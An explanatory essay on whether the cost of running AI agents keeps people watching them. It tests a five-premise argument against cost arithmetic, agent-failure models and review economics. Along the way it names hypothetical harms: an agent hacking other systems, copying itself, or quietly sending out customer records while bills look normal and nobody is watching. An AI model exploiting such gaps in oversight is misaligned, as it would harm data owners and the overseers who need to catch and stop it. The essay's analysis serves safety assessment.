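# Whether Operating Costs Limit How Long Advanced AI Systems Run Unsupervised

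## The claim that running costs keep AI systems under human attention

An advanced AI system costs money for every hour it works, because somebody has to pay for the specialised computer chips it occupies and the electricity they use. Some people conclude that nobody would leave such an expensive machine running for long without watching it. This matters for safety because many of the ways an AI system might do serious harm, such as breaking into other computers or copying itself elsewhere, take time, and someone watching could interrupt them. If cost alone guaranteed that someone was watching, much of the supervision of AI would happen without any separate effort to arrange it.

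The attention argument is the claim that high running costs will keep an AI system under human attention. It is more about people and their money than about computers, and it may hold for some systems but not others. Judging it requires some knowledge of what running an AI system involves.

### What it costs to run an AI system

A developer first trains a model by adjusting billions of numbers inside it, called weights, until its output is good enough to use. Training is a one-off expense, and often a huge one. Each later use of the model requires further computing, called inference. Running cost is the cost of the computing, hardware and electricity used for inference.

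A language model writes one token at a time, and a token averages about three quarters of an English word. Each new token needs another pass through the model's weights, which is why companies that sell access to models usually charge by the token. "Reasoning" models write long working notes before they answer, and the customer pays for those too. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) cites estimates that using ten times more computing for inference, the process of running a trained model, can improve performance on a task as much as using three to ten times more in training. A user might sensibly spend a thousand times more on a hard mathematical problem than on a simple one, so the same model may cost very little to run on one job and a great deal on another.

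Most users pay a provider by the token or rent chips in a data centre by the hour. An organisation that owns its chips has spent most of the money before it starts running a system, and each hour of running then costs it mainly electricity.

An agent is an AI model that takes a series of actions, using software or equipment, to reach a goal. If an agent is asked to fix a fault in a program, for example, the model processes the request and proposes a step, such as opening a file. Ordinary software carries out the step and adds the result to the text, and the model processes the whole text again to propose the next step. Each round requires more inference, over a longer text. Unlike a chatbot, an agent keeps working while its user is away, which makes long unsupervised runs a practical matter. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, a survey for economists, Hadfield and Koh (2025) think that within a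 decade agents may be doing complex work across the economy, over long periods and with little direct human oversight.

An agent-hour is one hour of clock time during which one agent is working, and an agent's burn rate is how much it costs per hour. The example from here on is an agent with a burn rate of $15 and a person whose time costs an employer $100 an hour. Both are round figures chosen for easy arithmetic, and real agents can have burn rates well below or above $15. If the example agent never stops, it costs $360 a day and about $131,000 a year.

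### What counts as unsupervised

An AI system runs unsupervised when no person is both following what it does and able to step in before harm is done. An engineer who reads the weekend's logs on Monday isn't supervising the system, because it is too late to stop anything it did. Nor is a manager who can shut the system down at any time but doesn't know what it is doing, and so has no reason to intervene.

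In practice, automated checks are replacing some human supervision. Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, used to ask its user to approve actions one at a time. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an automated check that instead reviews each action, allowing safe ones and blocking risky ones. On the definition above, a run under such a check is unsupervised unless a person also follows it. "Unsupervised" refers only to whether people are watching, so such a run need not be more dangerous. In Anthropic's own testing, the check caught more dangerous commands than manual review did.

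Customers are letting AI systems run longer without interruption, but this does not show that they have stopped watching. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the longest stretches of work in Claude Code nearly doubled in three months, from under 25 minutes to over 45. Because the rise was smooth across releases of new models, Anthropic infers that greater ability is not the only reason for it and that people could already have given the models more freedom than they did. Experienced users approved actions automatically more often, but they also interrupted more often, which suggests they were still paying attention.

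"Long" can also be misleading. Writers on agents often measure a task by the time a person would need for it, but an agent working around the clock may finish a two-week job in a few days. The claim that running costs keep systems under human attention concerns clock time, because that measures how long an agent can go unwatched. A fast agent can still do more damage in an unwatched hour than a slow one.

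### Three versions of the claim

The plainest recent statement of this claim is Margot Stakenborg's *On Economics of A(S)I Agents* (2026), an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site. Stakenborg reasons that an agent that posed a grave danger would need computing power to operate, and adds, "Compute costs money. Someone has to pay." Stakenborg argues that writers on AI safety undervalue this constraint. This much is hard to dispute, but people have drawn at least three conclusions from it that are easy to confuse.

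One view is that people watch AI systems closely because the systems are expensive to run. Stakenborg, a leading proponent of a form of this view, argues that when each failed attempt costs real money, the people who deploy agents "monitor closely and decompose aggressively", cutting long jobs into short ones and checking the work in between. Stakenborg gives equal weight to the converse, that once inference is cheap enough, letting an agent fail and try again costs less than paying someone to check it, so the incentive to supervise weakens. On this account, whether running costs keep AI systems under human attention depends on how high those costs are.

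Another conclusion, drawn mostly in discussions of stolen or runaway AI, is that the system will stop because the money runs out. Ryan Kidd's *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety* (2025), an essay for a training programme in AI safety research, argues that terrorists who stole one of the most capable models would struggle to find the money and machines to get much output from it. Ord also observes that a thief who takes a model's weights avoids the cost of training but still faces the full cost of inference. These points are sound for large-scale use but apply less to someone who wants a few excellent answers to a few dangerous questions. Ord concedes that greater reliance on inference may increase that risk, because more models could reach the necessary level if someone spent enough on each question.

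This version does not involve anyone's attention. An account with $900 in it keeps the example agent running for 60 hours, say from six on Friday evening to six on Monday morning. The agent then stops because the account is empty, after a weekend of work that nobody saw. The account may not even run out, because the payer may have arranged automatic top-ups or the agent may earn enough to cover its costs. In Stakenborg's own model, some agents sell their work for more than their computing costs.

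The remaining conclusion is that costly systems will be few enough for people to keep track of them. The writer Holden Karnofsky had described a scenario in which whoever trains the first human-level AI can use the same computers to run several hundred million copies of it for about a year each. When Kidd wrote in January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model at its highest setting cost about $3,000 per puzzle on a reasoning test. Kidd argued that if the first human-level systems were that expensive to run, a swarm of them was much less plausible. Ord made a similar case a month later in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) and has since restated it. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had estimated that the chips used to train a leading model could afterwards run "millions" of copies. If each copy needs a hundred times more inference, the same chips can run only a hundredth as many. Ord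 adds that the first human-level systems might for a while cost more than human labour, which would give researchers a chance to study them before they changed society.

One per cent of millions of systems is still tens of thousands, far too many for anyone who has to know what each is doing. Neither writer claims otherwise, since both are discussing how much and how quickly a new model would affect the world. High costs can also make systems harder to see. Ord points out that inference, unlike the largest training runs, does not need huge central sites. In a reply to Kidd, the writer Gwern argued that a company with a very costly model has good reason to keep it in-house and use it to train cheaper successors, so outsiders might never see it. Even *There may be powerful AI safety levers in the energy sector*, which considers electricity and its regulation as a means of oversight, predicts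 that this would work mainly where dangerous AI depends on large, concentrated and visible installations.

### The attention argument in five premises

Of these conclusions, only the one about watching would put a person in a position to step in. Written out in full, it rests on five premises:

1. An hour of operation is costly to the payer.
2. That cost makes watching worthwhile.
3. The payer sees the spending in time, and seeing the spending reveals the behaviour.
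4. The cost stays high.
5. The payer is someone who would stop a misbehaving system.

If all five premises are true, the system will not run unsupervised for long. If any of them is false, the argument does not support that conclusion, though someone may still monitor the system for another reason, such as a legal duty.

Whether an hour is costly (premise 1) can be calculated, and "Working out what an hour of operation costs" goes through the arithmetic. The words "to the payer" matter because a burn rate of $15 an hour would ruin most students within weeks but be negligible for a bank.

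Premise 2 seems plausible because people do guard expensive things, but watching also costs money, $100 an hour in the example. A payer who cares about money will weigh that cost against what watching might save. "Deciding whether watching the system is worth the money" makes that comparison.

Premise 3 concerns both timing and information. A payer who relies on the monthly bill learns nothing until it arrives. Until then, the detection delay grows, which is the time between the start of unwanted activity and the moment a responsible person learns of it. Even then, the payer may learn little from the bill, because an agent that spends an hour sending customer records to a stranger can cost the same $15 as one that spends the hour on its proper work. "Finding out who sees the spending, and how soon" tests both points, and "Checking an industrial installation" applies the first three premises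 to a plant, where the company may own the computers and no hourly bill exists.

Falling inference costs count against the assumption that the cost stays high (premise 4). Kidd estimates, in the same essay that gives the figure of $3,000 a puzzle, that these costs fall about tenfold a year. At that rate, the example agent's work would cost $1.50 an hour after one year and 15 cents after two, if the job and the quality stayed the same. In the forum debate *Will the AGIs be able to run the civilisation?* one participant replied to similar cost figures that the first models with a given ability may be extremely expensive to run, but the ability need not stay expensive. However, buyers may spend the savings on larger models and longer reasoning. The section "Estimating how long the cost will stay high" compares these two effects.

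The remaining premise (premise 5) concerns the payer's motives, the subject of "Asking who pays for the computing". A criminal who rents chips to attack a hospital sees the spending, understands what it is for, and doesn't want to stop it. Stakenborg explicitly sets deliberate misuse aside. If the agent runs on a stolen account, the person paying the bill would want to stop it but doesn't know it exists.

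### What a safety assurance must show

The attention argument is often true as a generalization, which accounts for much of its appeal. Owners of costly things do tend to look after them. But a safety assurance has to be a reasoned case, with evidence, that a named system will not cause unacceptable harm in a stated use. Whoever offers one must specify what harm would be unacceptable, identify what prevents it, and provide evidence that the prevention works even under bad conditions. Similarly, a car inspector would still require a brake test for an expensive car, even though people who have paid a lot for a car generally keep its brakes in order.

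A description of a firm's habits can be accurate and still leave out the exceptions. Suppose a firm follows the example agent closely for 51 weeks of the year and leaves it running unattended for the week of the winter holiday. "The firm watches its agent" is true 98 per cent of the time, but it does not cover the remaining week, when the agent runs for 168 hours at a cost of $2,520.

Price also lacks the maintainer that engineers expect a safeguard to have. Suppliers set prices for commercial reasons, and when one halves its price, nobody warns that a protection has weakened. If a safety case depends on a burn rate of $15, someone has to keep checking the rate and revise the case when it changes.

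The number of premises also weakens the argument. A reader who was 90 per cent sure of each of the five, and treated them as independent, could be only 59 per cent sure that all five were true. They are not independent, since a steep fall in price would make several false at once. If they tend to be true or false together, the figure lies somewhere between 59 and 90 per cent. That may be enough confidence to forecast how a company will behave. But where the system could do serious harm, even a one-in-ten chance that the reason for expecting someone to be watching is mistaken is a large risk to leave without another safeguard.

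## Working out what an hour of operation costs

The attention argument begins with a price, so judging it for a particular system requires knowing roughly what that system costs to run for an hour. A customer can multiply the tokens an agent uses by the provider's prices, a renter can multiply hours of chip time by the rental rate, and an owner can multiply the power a machine draws by the electricity rate. For the same agent, these estimates can differ by a factor of ten or more, because an electricity bill leaves out the price of the machine, while a token price has to cover the electricity, the machine and usually a profit.

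This section uses frontier models and open-weight models as examples. A frontier model is one of the most capable at the time, and its developer usually sells access to it while keeping it on computers the developer controls. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone with a suitable machine can download and run the model. Prices change often, and several of those below are round assumptions that readers should replace with figures from a current price list.

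### Tokens multiplied by price

Providers set separate prices for input tokens, which the model reads, and output tokens, which it writes. An output token usually costs several times as much as an input token, but an agent reads far more than it writes because it rereads the whole text at every step. *Observations on AI agent token consumption* gives a ratio of roughly 153 input tokens to each output token in programming work, compared with 1.33 in ordinary chat. Most of that input is text the model has read before. Providers keep the results of reading it in a cache and charge less for reusing them. In *AgentX*, a test of how well chips handle programming agents, Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) report that over 95 per cent of the input was already in the cache.

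The model's speed limits how much it can write in an hour. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026), a test of how well agents manage their own running time, measured about 80 tokens a second for Fable 5.1, a frontier model from Anthropic. If an agent writes at that speed for half of each hour and waits for other software during the rest, it writes 144,000 tokens an hour and, at 153 tokens read for each one written, reads about 22 million. At assumed prices of $25 per million output tokens, $5 per million new input tokens and 50 cents per million cached input tokens, the output costs $3.60, the new input about $5.50 and the cached input about $10.50, for a total of roughly $20 an hour.

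More than half of that sum pays for rereading old text. At full price for every input token, the same hour would cost about $114, so an estimate that ignores the cache discount can be almost six times too high. The text also grows during a run, so the tenth hour may cost more than the first unless the agent trims its records.

According to OpenTrain's entry on the research behind the 153-to-one ratio, token use also differs widely from run to run, and human experts' ratings of a task's difficulty only weakly predict how many tokens it will take. The models were poor at forecasting their own use and consistently guessed too low. A payer who wants a reliable figure therefore has to measure several real runs.

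A much broader calculation gives figures of a similar size. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, a summary of work by the research group Epoch AI, estimated what AI companies could earn from the chips that manufacturers will produce through 2027. If companies sold a fifth of that computing at current token prices, annual revenue would be between $2.6 trillion and $5.3 trillion. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that the hardware could run 33 million to 171 million frontier agents at once. Dividing the revenue by a fifth of the hours those agents could run in a year gives $9 to $92 per agent-hour, depending on which ends of the two ranges belong together. The $20 worked out above is towards the lower end.

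### Chip-hours multiplied by the rental price

Rented chips are billed by the hour, however much the agent uses them. A large model needs more memory than one chip has, so the renter usually takes a whole server. At an assumed $4 per chip-hour, a server with eight chips costs $32 an hour. An agent running alone on the server therefore costs $32 an hour, but if 64 agents share it, each costs 50 cents an hour.

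The number of agents sharing the hardware can matter much more than the rental price. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models and hardware, points out that adding agents raises the total work a system does but slows each agent down, which limits sharing. Its *AA-AgentPerf Methodology* describes a test that measures this trade-off with recorded programming jobs and reports the work done per dollar of hourly rental. A renter can use such results to find out how many agents a server can run at an acceptable speed, then divide the hourly rental price by that number to get the hourly cost per agent.

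Outsiders can't rent chips to run a frontier model whose weights are secret, but they can estimate how much hardware it needs. By Li and Bye's figures, the chips that could run 33 million to 171 million frontier agents could instead run about 1.9 billion agents using DeepSeek V4 Pro, an efficient open-weight model. A frontier agent therefore needs roughly 11 to 58 times as much hardware. If the open-weight agent costs 50 cents an hour in chip time, a frontier agent costs about $5.50 to $29 an hour.

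Waiting also costs more on a rented server. Suppose an agent sends a question and waits twelve hours overnight for the answer. The wait costs almost nothing if the agent's owner pays by the token, but $384 if the agent has a rented server to itself. The bill therefore gives a renter a reason to notice an idle agent, but not a customer who pays by the token. It gives neither of them a reason to look more closely at a busy agent that is doing the wrong thing.

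### Kilowatts multiplied by the electricity tariff

Electricity is the smallest part of an hour's cost. In its model of a large American data centre, Epoch AI uses a tariff of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour and assumes that cooling and other overheads add 14 per cent to the power the computers draw. If each chip and its share of the server draws 2 kilowatts, the eight-chip server uses about 18 kilowatts including overheads, and its electricity costs $1.52 an hour. Divided among 64 open-weight agents, that is about 2.4 cents each. A frontier agent that needs 11 to 58 times as much hardware would use between 26 cents and $1.37 of electricity an hour.

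A person running a smaller open-weight model at home or in an office can measure the machine's power draw with a meter and work out the hourly cost. For example, a workstation that draws 1 kilowatt at a household rate of 20 cents per kilowatt-hour uses 20 cents of electricity an hour, which is $4.80 a day or $1,752 a year. If the workstation costs $10,000 and runs without a break for five years, the purchase price adds 23 cents an hour, for a total of 43 cents.

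This owner doesn't pay by the token but can calculate a per-token price from the hourly cost. At an assumed 40 output tokens a second, the machine produces 144,000 tokens an hour, at a cost of about $3 per million. The owner can compare this with what a hosting company charges to run the same model.

| Method | Frontier model in a data centre, per agent-hour | Smaller open-weight model on the owner's workstation, per agent-hour |
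|---|---|---|
| Tokens × price | about $20 | no bill (equivalent to 43 cents) |
| Chip-hours × rental price | about $5.50 to $29 | 23 cents, from the purchase price |
| Kilowatts × tariff | about 26 cents to $1.37 | 20 cents |

These illustrations rest partly on assumed prices, but ordinary price changes would not close the gap between the columns. A year of continuous work at $20 an hour costs about $175,000, which somebody in most organisations would have to approve. A year on the workstation at 43 cents an hour costs under $3,800, mostly for a machine that the owner may have bought for another purpose. Premise 1, that an hour of operation is costly to the payer, may hold for a frontier agent but fails for the workstation in almost any setting.

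### A measured case

*AgentTime* is useful because published costs for long agent runs are uncommon. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko gave three agents the same 222 tasks and asked each agent to work on every task for three different lengths of time, from about a minute to 60 hours, for a total of 666 runs per agent. At the providers' list prices, the runs cost about $3,000 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (an average of $4.50 per run), $9,000 for Fable 5.1 ($13.50 per run) and $12,000 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ($18 per run).

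Converting the cost of runs into a cost per hour takes more care, because neither reported dollar amount covers the same set of runs as the reported hours. The researchers state that this part of the study took about 1,700 agent-hours and that access to models for the whole project was worth about $86,000. Dividing the $24,000 for the three sets of runs by 1,700 hours gives about $14 an hour, and dividing the $86,000 gives about $51.

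The $86,000 overstates the cost of the 1,700 hours because it includes $10,000 for separate runs in which the agents had no set time to fill and $3,000 for side experiments, and those hours cover neither. Another $48,000 is the value, at list prices, of work the researchers did through subscriptions. The cost statement doesn't break this sum down by experiment. The remaining $25,000 paid for timed runs through accounts that charge by the token.

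The $24,000 has the opposite fault because it covers only the 1,998 runs in the three sets of 666, while the 1,700 hours cover 3,442 attempts. Including the cost of the other 1,400-plus attempts, or excluding their hours, could only raise the hourly rate, so the true average is at least $14. It is at most about $43, which assumes that all the subscription use went on the timed runs, at a cost of $73,000.

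Only Astra's hourly cost can be estimated a little more precisely. The researchers asked each agent for more than 600 hours of work in total, and Astra generally kept close to the time requested. If it also did so on the longest jobs, its $12,000 comes to no more than about $20 an hour. Some of those hours cost little because Astra sometimes finished early and slept until the time was up.

These rates are for models set to their highest level of reasoning effort, so lower settings should cost less. The rates also exclude the computers the agents worked on, which are separate from the chips that ran the models. Renting those computers cost about $7,000 over the whole project, which adds at most about $4 to each of the 1,700 hours. An organisation whose agents need more powerful computers, for example to train other models, would probably pay more.

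### The dispute over hourly cost

Researchers who compare the cost of AI with that of human labour often count hours by how long a task takes a skilled person, not how long the AI runs. Much of their data comes from METR, a research group that tests what AI systems can do without human help. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds at half the tasks that take a skilled person two hours, even if the model finishes them in ten minutes.

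Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), defined a model's hourly cost as the cost of doing a task at its time horizon, divided by that horizon. For example, a model that spends $26 on a task at its two-hour horizon has an hourly cost of $13. These are hours of human work, so if the model finishes the task in 30 minutes, it spends $52 per hour of clock time, which is its burn rate. Only the burn rate measures how fast an agent spends money while running unsupervised.

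Ord had first asked METR for the costs of its tests, and METR warned that these figures would be misleading. To find the best a model can do, METR keeps spending until the model's score stops rising, and often goes well past that point. METR (2026) describes this as roughly equivalent to reporting a score at the highest reasonable level of spending. To learn what an ability costs, a researcher would instead fix the score and look for the least spending that reaches it.

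Ord therefore worked from a chart that METR had published with its results for OpenAI's GPT-5. For each model, a curve shows how the time horizon grows as the spending allowed per task rises. The curve for people is nearly straight, since an eight-hour job costs about eight times as much as a one-hour job. The models' curves climb and then flatten, because extra spending adds less and less to the time horizon. Ord drew lines of constant hourly cost across the chart and found the cheapest line that each model's curve touched.

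At their cheapest points, the models cost between 40 cents an hour, for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and $40 an hour, for OpenAI's o3. The human rate was $120 an hour. Costs were much higher near the limit of what each model could do. Grok 4 rose to $13 an hour, and GPT-5 rose from about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks to $120 an hour on two-hour tasks. At its full horizon of an hour and a half, o3 cost $350 an hour, or $525 per task, and failed half the time. A person would have done the same task for $180.

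Ord took this as moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially as models improved, but he noted that the chart covered only a few models. He also noted that METR had apparently estimated prices for o3 and GPT-5 from those of an older, more expensive model, so their true costs could be several times lower.

A 2026 reply based on METR's records of individual runs found much lower costs. Its author selected runs in which a model succeeded at a task 0.79 to 1.29 times as long as the model's time horizon, estimated the cost of each run from its tokens, and divided that by what a person would have cost. For current frontier models, this cost ratio was typically about 3 per cent, and it showed no upward trend from one model to the next. By this measure, Ord's method overstated hourly cost by a factor of 9 to 64, depending on the model.

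The gap arises mainly because Ord's figure depends on the most a model may spend on any task, while the reply uses the typical cost of successful tasks. Suppose an agent solves nine two-hour tasks for $2 each and one eight-hour task for $40, and METR would put its horizon at two hours only if the eight-hour success counted. The allowance must then be at least $40 per task. Dividing $40 by the two-hour horizon gives $20 an hour, although the two-hour tasks cost $1 per hour of human work and the eight-hour task cost only $5 per hour. GPT-5's records show the same pattern. Its successful runs on tasks of one to two hours had a median cost of $1.29, but Ord's method needs an allowance of more than $10 to credit it with a horizon of that length.

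The reply has the better method for estimating the everyday cost of an agent. It has its own bias, since it counts only successful runs and a model may succeed mainly at cheap tasks. Adding failed runs raised the ratio for OpenAI's early reasoning models, including o3, whose failed runs were also expensive, but changed it little for most others. A buyer also has to pay for failures. If half the attempts fail and each costs as much as a success, a ratio of 3 per cent becomes 6 per cent. The reply may also overstate costs, because it priced tokens as if half were input and half output. If agents really read 153 tokens for each one they write, they cost less than this assumption implies, although it roughly matched the few runs for which METR had recorded an exact cost.

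Ord's approach is still useful for setting an agent's spending limit, because a limit set at the typical cost would stop the hardest jobs before they finished. It is weaker evidence that the typical hour is getting more expensive. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* points out that bills can rise because models cost more to run on the same task, or because they do longer tasks, which would cost more whoever did them. Redwood suspects that progress in 2025 mostly didn't require more spending relative to what a human would cost, with some exceptions, such as the systems that won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

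The figure of 3 per cent is consistent with a burn rate of $20 an hour. If a person costs $100 an hour, an agent at 3 per cent does an hour's worth of human work for $3. An agent with a burn rate of $20 therefore does nearly seven hours' worth of human work in each hour it runs. It is very cheap for the work it does but still costs $480 a day, so a low cost ratio doesn't by itself refute premise 1. A faster agent with the same ratio would cost more per hour.

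All these models are now old, and METR has since tried a measure based directly on money. The Decoder reported that METR gave six newer models a program that people had already made very fast and asked them to speed it up further, with up to $10,000 to spend on each run. From interviews and other evidence, METR estimated that people need about 16 hours for each further 1 per cent speed-up, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. It then estimated each model's "expenditure horizon", the level of spending above which human labour is better value. The results ranged from $0 to $3,300. METR called the human figure very uncertain, but the test suggests that an agent can still cost more than a person for the same gain on hard research problems, whereas the 3 per cent ratio came from tasks that the models could already do.

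The earlier calculations may not be easy to repeat for the latest models. In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Ord's calculation and the one in the reply both need a time horizon to work out what an hour costs. A payer who wants only the burn rate can divide the bill by the hours the agent ran, without needing a time horizon.

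### What one more hour costs

The figures so far are averages, but a payer deciding whether to leave an agent running may care more about marginal cost, which is the extra cost of running it for one more hour. For a customer who pays by the token, the two are about the same, because the charges stop when the agent stops. An owner of computers has already paid for the hardware, so the marginal cost is much lower than the average.

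Epoch AI estimates that a typical AI data centre whose computers can draw one gigawatt costs about $38 billion to build and equip and $0.9 billion a year to operate. Spread evenly over an assumed five-year life, the $38 billion comes to $7.6 billion a year, which brings the annual total to $8.5 billion. Shutting the data centre down would save at most the $0.9 billion, or about 11 per cent of that total. The actual saving would be smaller because the owner would still owe property tax and would probably keep most of the staff. Electricity comes to about $590 million a year, or 7 per cent of the total, based on Epoch AI's tariff, overheads and assumed average use of 71 per cent.

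The five-year life is a simplification, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on it. Epoch AI also gets about $8.5 billion a year using a method that gives different parts of the data centre different lifespans and includes the cost of capital. If the computers last only three years, the yearly cost rises to about $13 billion and operating costs fall to 7 per cent of it, while a seven-year life gives about $7 billion and 13 per cent. An earlier Epoch AI estimate put construction and equipment at $44 billion per gigawatt, which would make the possible saving even smaller.

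For one chip that draws 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server's power, these figures give an average cost of about $1.94 per hour over the year. The electricity for a busy hour costs about 19 cents. The owner owes most of the $1.94 even when the chip is idle, so leaving it idle overnight saves very little. Owners therefore want their chips busy at all hours, and agents that can work through the night without anyone present are a convenient way to do that. High hardware costs give owners a reason to run more agents unsupervised, although these costs are supposed to keep people watching.

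The cost of an hour of operation depends partly on whether someone else wants the chip. Sevilla, in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, estimates that demand for tokens is growing much faster than the capacity to supply them. When customers are waiting, each hour that an owner gives to an in-house agent is a lost sale that may be worth several dollars, so the owner has a reason to ask what the agent is achieving. That reason disappears when demand drops at night or at weekends, or when the chips can't be rented to outsiders because they hold confidential work.

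Some customers face a similar gap. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko got about $1,200 of use, at list prices, from each week of a subscription, enough for 60 hours at $20 an hour. A subscriber who hasn't reached the plan's limit pays nothing extra for another hour, and the same is true of a company that has reserved a server for a year at a fixed price.

Premise 1 should therefore be judged by the hourly amount that whoever pays for the agent would save by stopping it. Over the 60 hours from Friday evening to Monday morning, a customer whose token charges come to $15 an hour would save $900. An owner whose agent had a spare 2-kilowatt chip to itself would save about $11 in electricity.

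## Deciding whether watching the system is worth the money

A payer who stops a misbehaving agent early saves some of its running cost, but someone has to spend paid time watching for the misbehaviour. Premise 2 of the attention argument is that the running cost makes watching worthwhile. In the example, where the agent costs $15 an hour and a person costs $100, constant attention would cost almost seven times as much as the agent.

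### The most attention that computing can pay for

Watching pays when:

loss prevented per hour of operation > share of a person's time × that person's hourly cost

The loss on the left is the average of everything the payer would lose without a watcher: wasted computing, the cost of redoing the work, and damage such as deleted files. Running cost determines only the wasted computing, which can't exceed the burn rate because an agent can't waste more than it spends. If computing were the payer's only concern, the share of a person's time worth buying would be at most the agent's burn rate divided by the person's hourly cost. For the example agent that is $15 ÷ $100, or 9 minutes in each hour.

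Few real cases would reach that ceiling, because it assumes that every unwatched hour would be completely wasted and that the watcher would prevent all of that waste. If the agent wastes one hour in five and the watcher prevents all the waste, the saving is $3 an hour, which pays for less than 2 minutes of the watcher's time.

The ceiling depends on both the system's running cost and the watcher's wage. For each hour of running, it is 12 minutes of watching for the frontier agent priced earlier at $20 an hour, and about 15 seconds for the workstation at 43 cents an hour. Hiring a watcher at $25 an hour would raise the example agent's ceiling to 36 minutes, though someone at that wage may not understand what the agent is doing. On a run that costs $500 an hour, a full-time watcher at $100 an hour would cover their wage by preventing a fifth of the run from going to waste. The attention argument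 is strongest for runs that expensive.

A brief check can be worth far more than it costs. Suppose the example agent starts at six on Friday evening and gets stuck an hour later. A five-minute check at eight o'clock costs about $8 and can save the remaining 58 hours and $870. This is a reason to check once on Friday evening, or to set an alarm for stalled runs, rather than to watch all weekend.

A person also can't follow what an agent does in 9 or 12 minutes. The $20 agent writes 144,000 tokens an hour, or about 108,000 words. Someone who reads 250 words a minute gets through 3,000 words in 12 minutes, less than 3 per cent of the hour's output. The watcher has to rely on summaries or pick out the actions that look important, and may miss a harmful step.

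### A large bill for a thousand agents

A company that runs 1,000 of the example agents around the clock pays $15,000 an hour, or about $131 million a year. Its finance department will certainly know about the project, but another $15,000 an hour would pay for only 150 people to watch the agents at any one time. Each agent would get at most 9 minutes of attention an hour. If each person watched only one agent, the other 850 would be unsupervised.

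Some kinds of monitoring cost less per agent in a large fleet. A monitoring program that costs $1 million a year adds only about 11 cents to each agent-hour. If all the agents share a fault, a person who finds it in one can have it corrected in all of them, so watching a small sample may save much more than it costs. The owner of a large fleet therefore has good reason to buy automated checks and inspect samples, but most of the agents still run without a person watching them.

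### What failed attempts cost

How much watching can save depends on how often agents fail. Stakenborg (2026) estimates this in *Agent Economics* with a model of what it costs to get one usable result. Stakenborg published the essay in February and revised it a day later, after Ord pointed out evidence against one of its assumptions.

The original assumption, which came from Ord's own earlier work, was that an agent runs the same risk of failing at every point in a task, however far it has got. Statisticians call this a constant hazard. Every extra stretch of work as long as the agent's time horizon then halves its chance of success:

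chance of success = 0.5^(task length ÷ time horizon)

An agent with a five-hour horizon would complete half of five-hour tasks, a quarter of ten-hour tasks and a sixteenth of twenty-hour tasks.

The evidence against this was Gus Hamilton's reanalysis of METR's data, which suggested that the risk falls as a task goes on, so that an agent that gets through the early steps becomes less likely to fail. Hamilton fitted a Weibull curve, a formula that engineers use to describe how long parts last before they break. It adds one number, κ (kappa), to the calculation. The essay writes the formula differently, but it is equivalent to:

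chance of success = 0.5^((task length ÷ time horizon)^κ)

When κ is 1, this is the constant-hazard formula. The further κ is below 1, the faster the risk falls. Hamilton estimated κ at about 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models and 0.37 for people, and Stakenborg uses 0.7. The constant-hazard and Weibull formulas fit the data about equally well because METR had few very long tasks, but they give very different results for those tasks. For an 80-hour task and a five-hour horizon, the constant-hazard formula implies 65,536 attempts per success, while the Weibull formula implies 125.

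The expected number of attempts is 1 divided by the chance of success, and the payer pays for computing and review on each one. In Stakenborg's base case, an agent takes 80 steps per hour of task length, which is the time a person would need to do the task rather than clock time. At 22 cents a step, computing costs $17.60 per hour of task length, which is within the range of hourly costs that researchers dispute. Reviewing each attempt takes a fifth of the time a person would need to do the task, so a reviewer who costs $150 an hour adds $30 per hour of task length.

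For an eight-hour task and a five-hour horizon, the calculation goes as follows:

1. The task is 8 ÷ 5 = 1.6 times the horizon, and 1.6 to the power 0.7 is 1.39.
2. The chance of success is 0.5 to the power 1.39, or 38.2 per cent.
3. The expected number of attempts is 1 ÷ 0.382, or 2.62.
4. Each attempt uses 8 × $17.60 = $140.80 of computing, so 2.62 attempts use $369.
5. Each attempt needs 8 × $30 = $240 of review, so 2.62 attempts need $629.
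6. The total is $998, against $1,200 for a person to do the task.

Review makes up 63 per cent of the total, and Stakenborg concludes that human checking limits what agents can profitably do more than computing does. The watching inequality leads to the same conclusion. With computing at $17.60 per hour of work and a reviewer at $150 an hour, wasted computing could justify at most 7 minutes of review per hour of work, but the reviewer in the model spends 12. The rest of the review is for checking whether the result is any good. A reviewer can do that after the agent has finished, so the run itself may be unsupervised even when there is a lot of review.

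The weakest part of the model is how it converts the chance of success into a number of attempts, because it assumes that each new attempt is as likely to succeed as the last. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of about two and a quarter hours always succeeded at roughly a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying a task that the agent always fails only wastes money, so the payer has a reason to investigate after a few failures. The smooth curve is also too simple for short tasks. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, finds that tasks hardly get harder for AI as the time they take people rises from 2 to 30 minutes, although they do get harder with length over most other ranges.

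### Splitting the job and checking each piece

Stakenborg argues that costs keep agents supervised because failure becomes expensive on long tasks. An agent with a 40-hour horizon would need about 3.1 attempts to finish an 80-hour task in one piece, at a total cost of $11,741, barely less than the $12,000 a person would charge. If the payer divides the task into eight ten-hour pieces, the agent completes each piece 77 per cent of the time, and each costs about $620 on average, including review. The whole job then costs about $5,000, plus the cost of coordinating the pieces, and somebody checks the work every ten hours of task length instead of every 80.

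This saving depends on the checks between the pieces. If eight agents did the pieces one after another without checks, the job would succeed only if all eight did, and the formula gives a 12 per cent chance of that. One agent doing the whole job would succeed 32 per cent of the time. Anyone paying for a long job therefore has a strong financial reason to check it at intervals.

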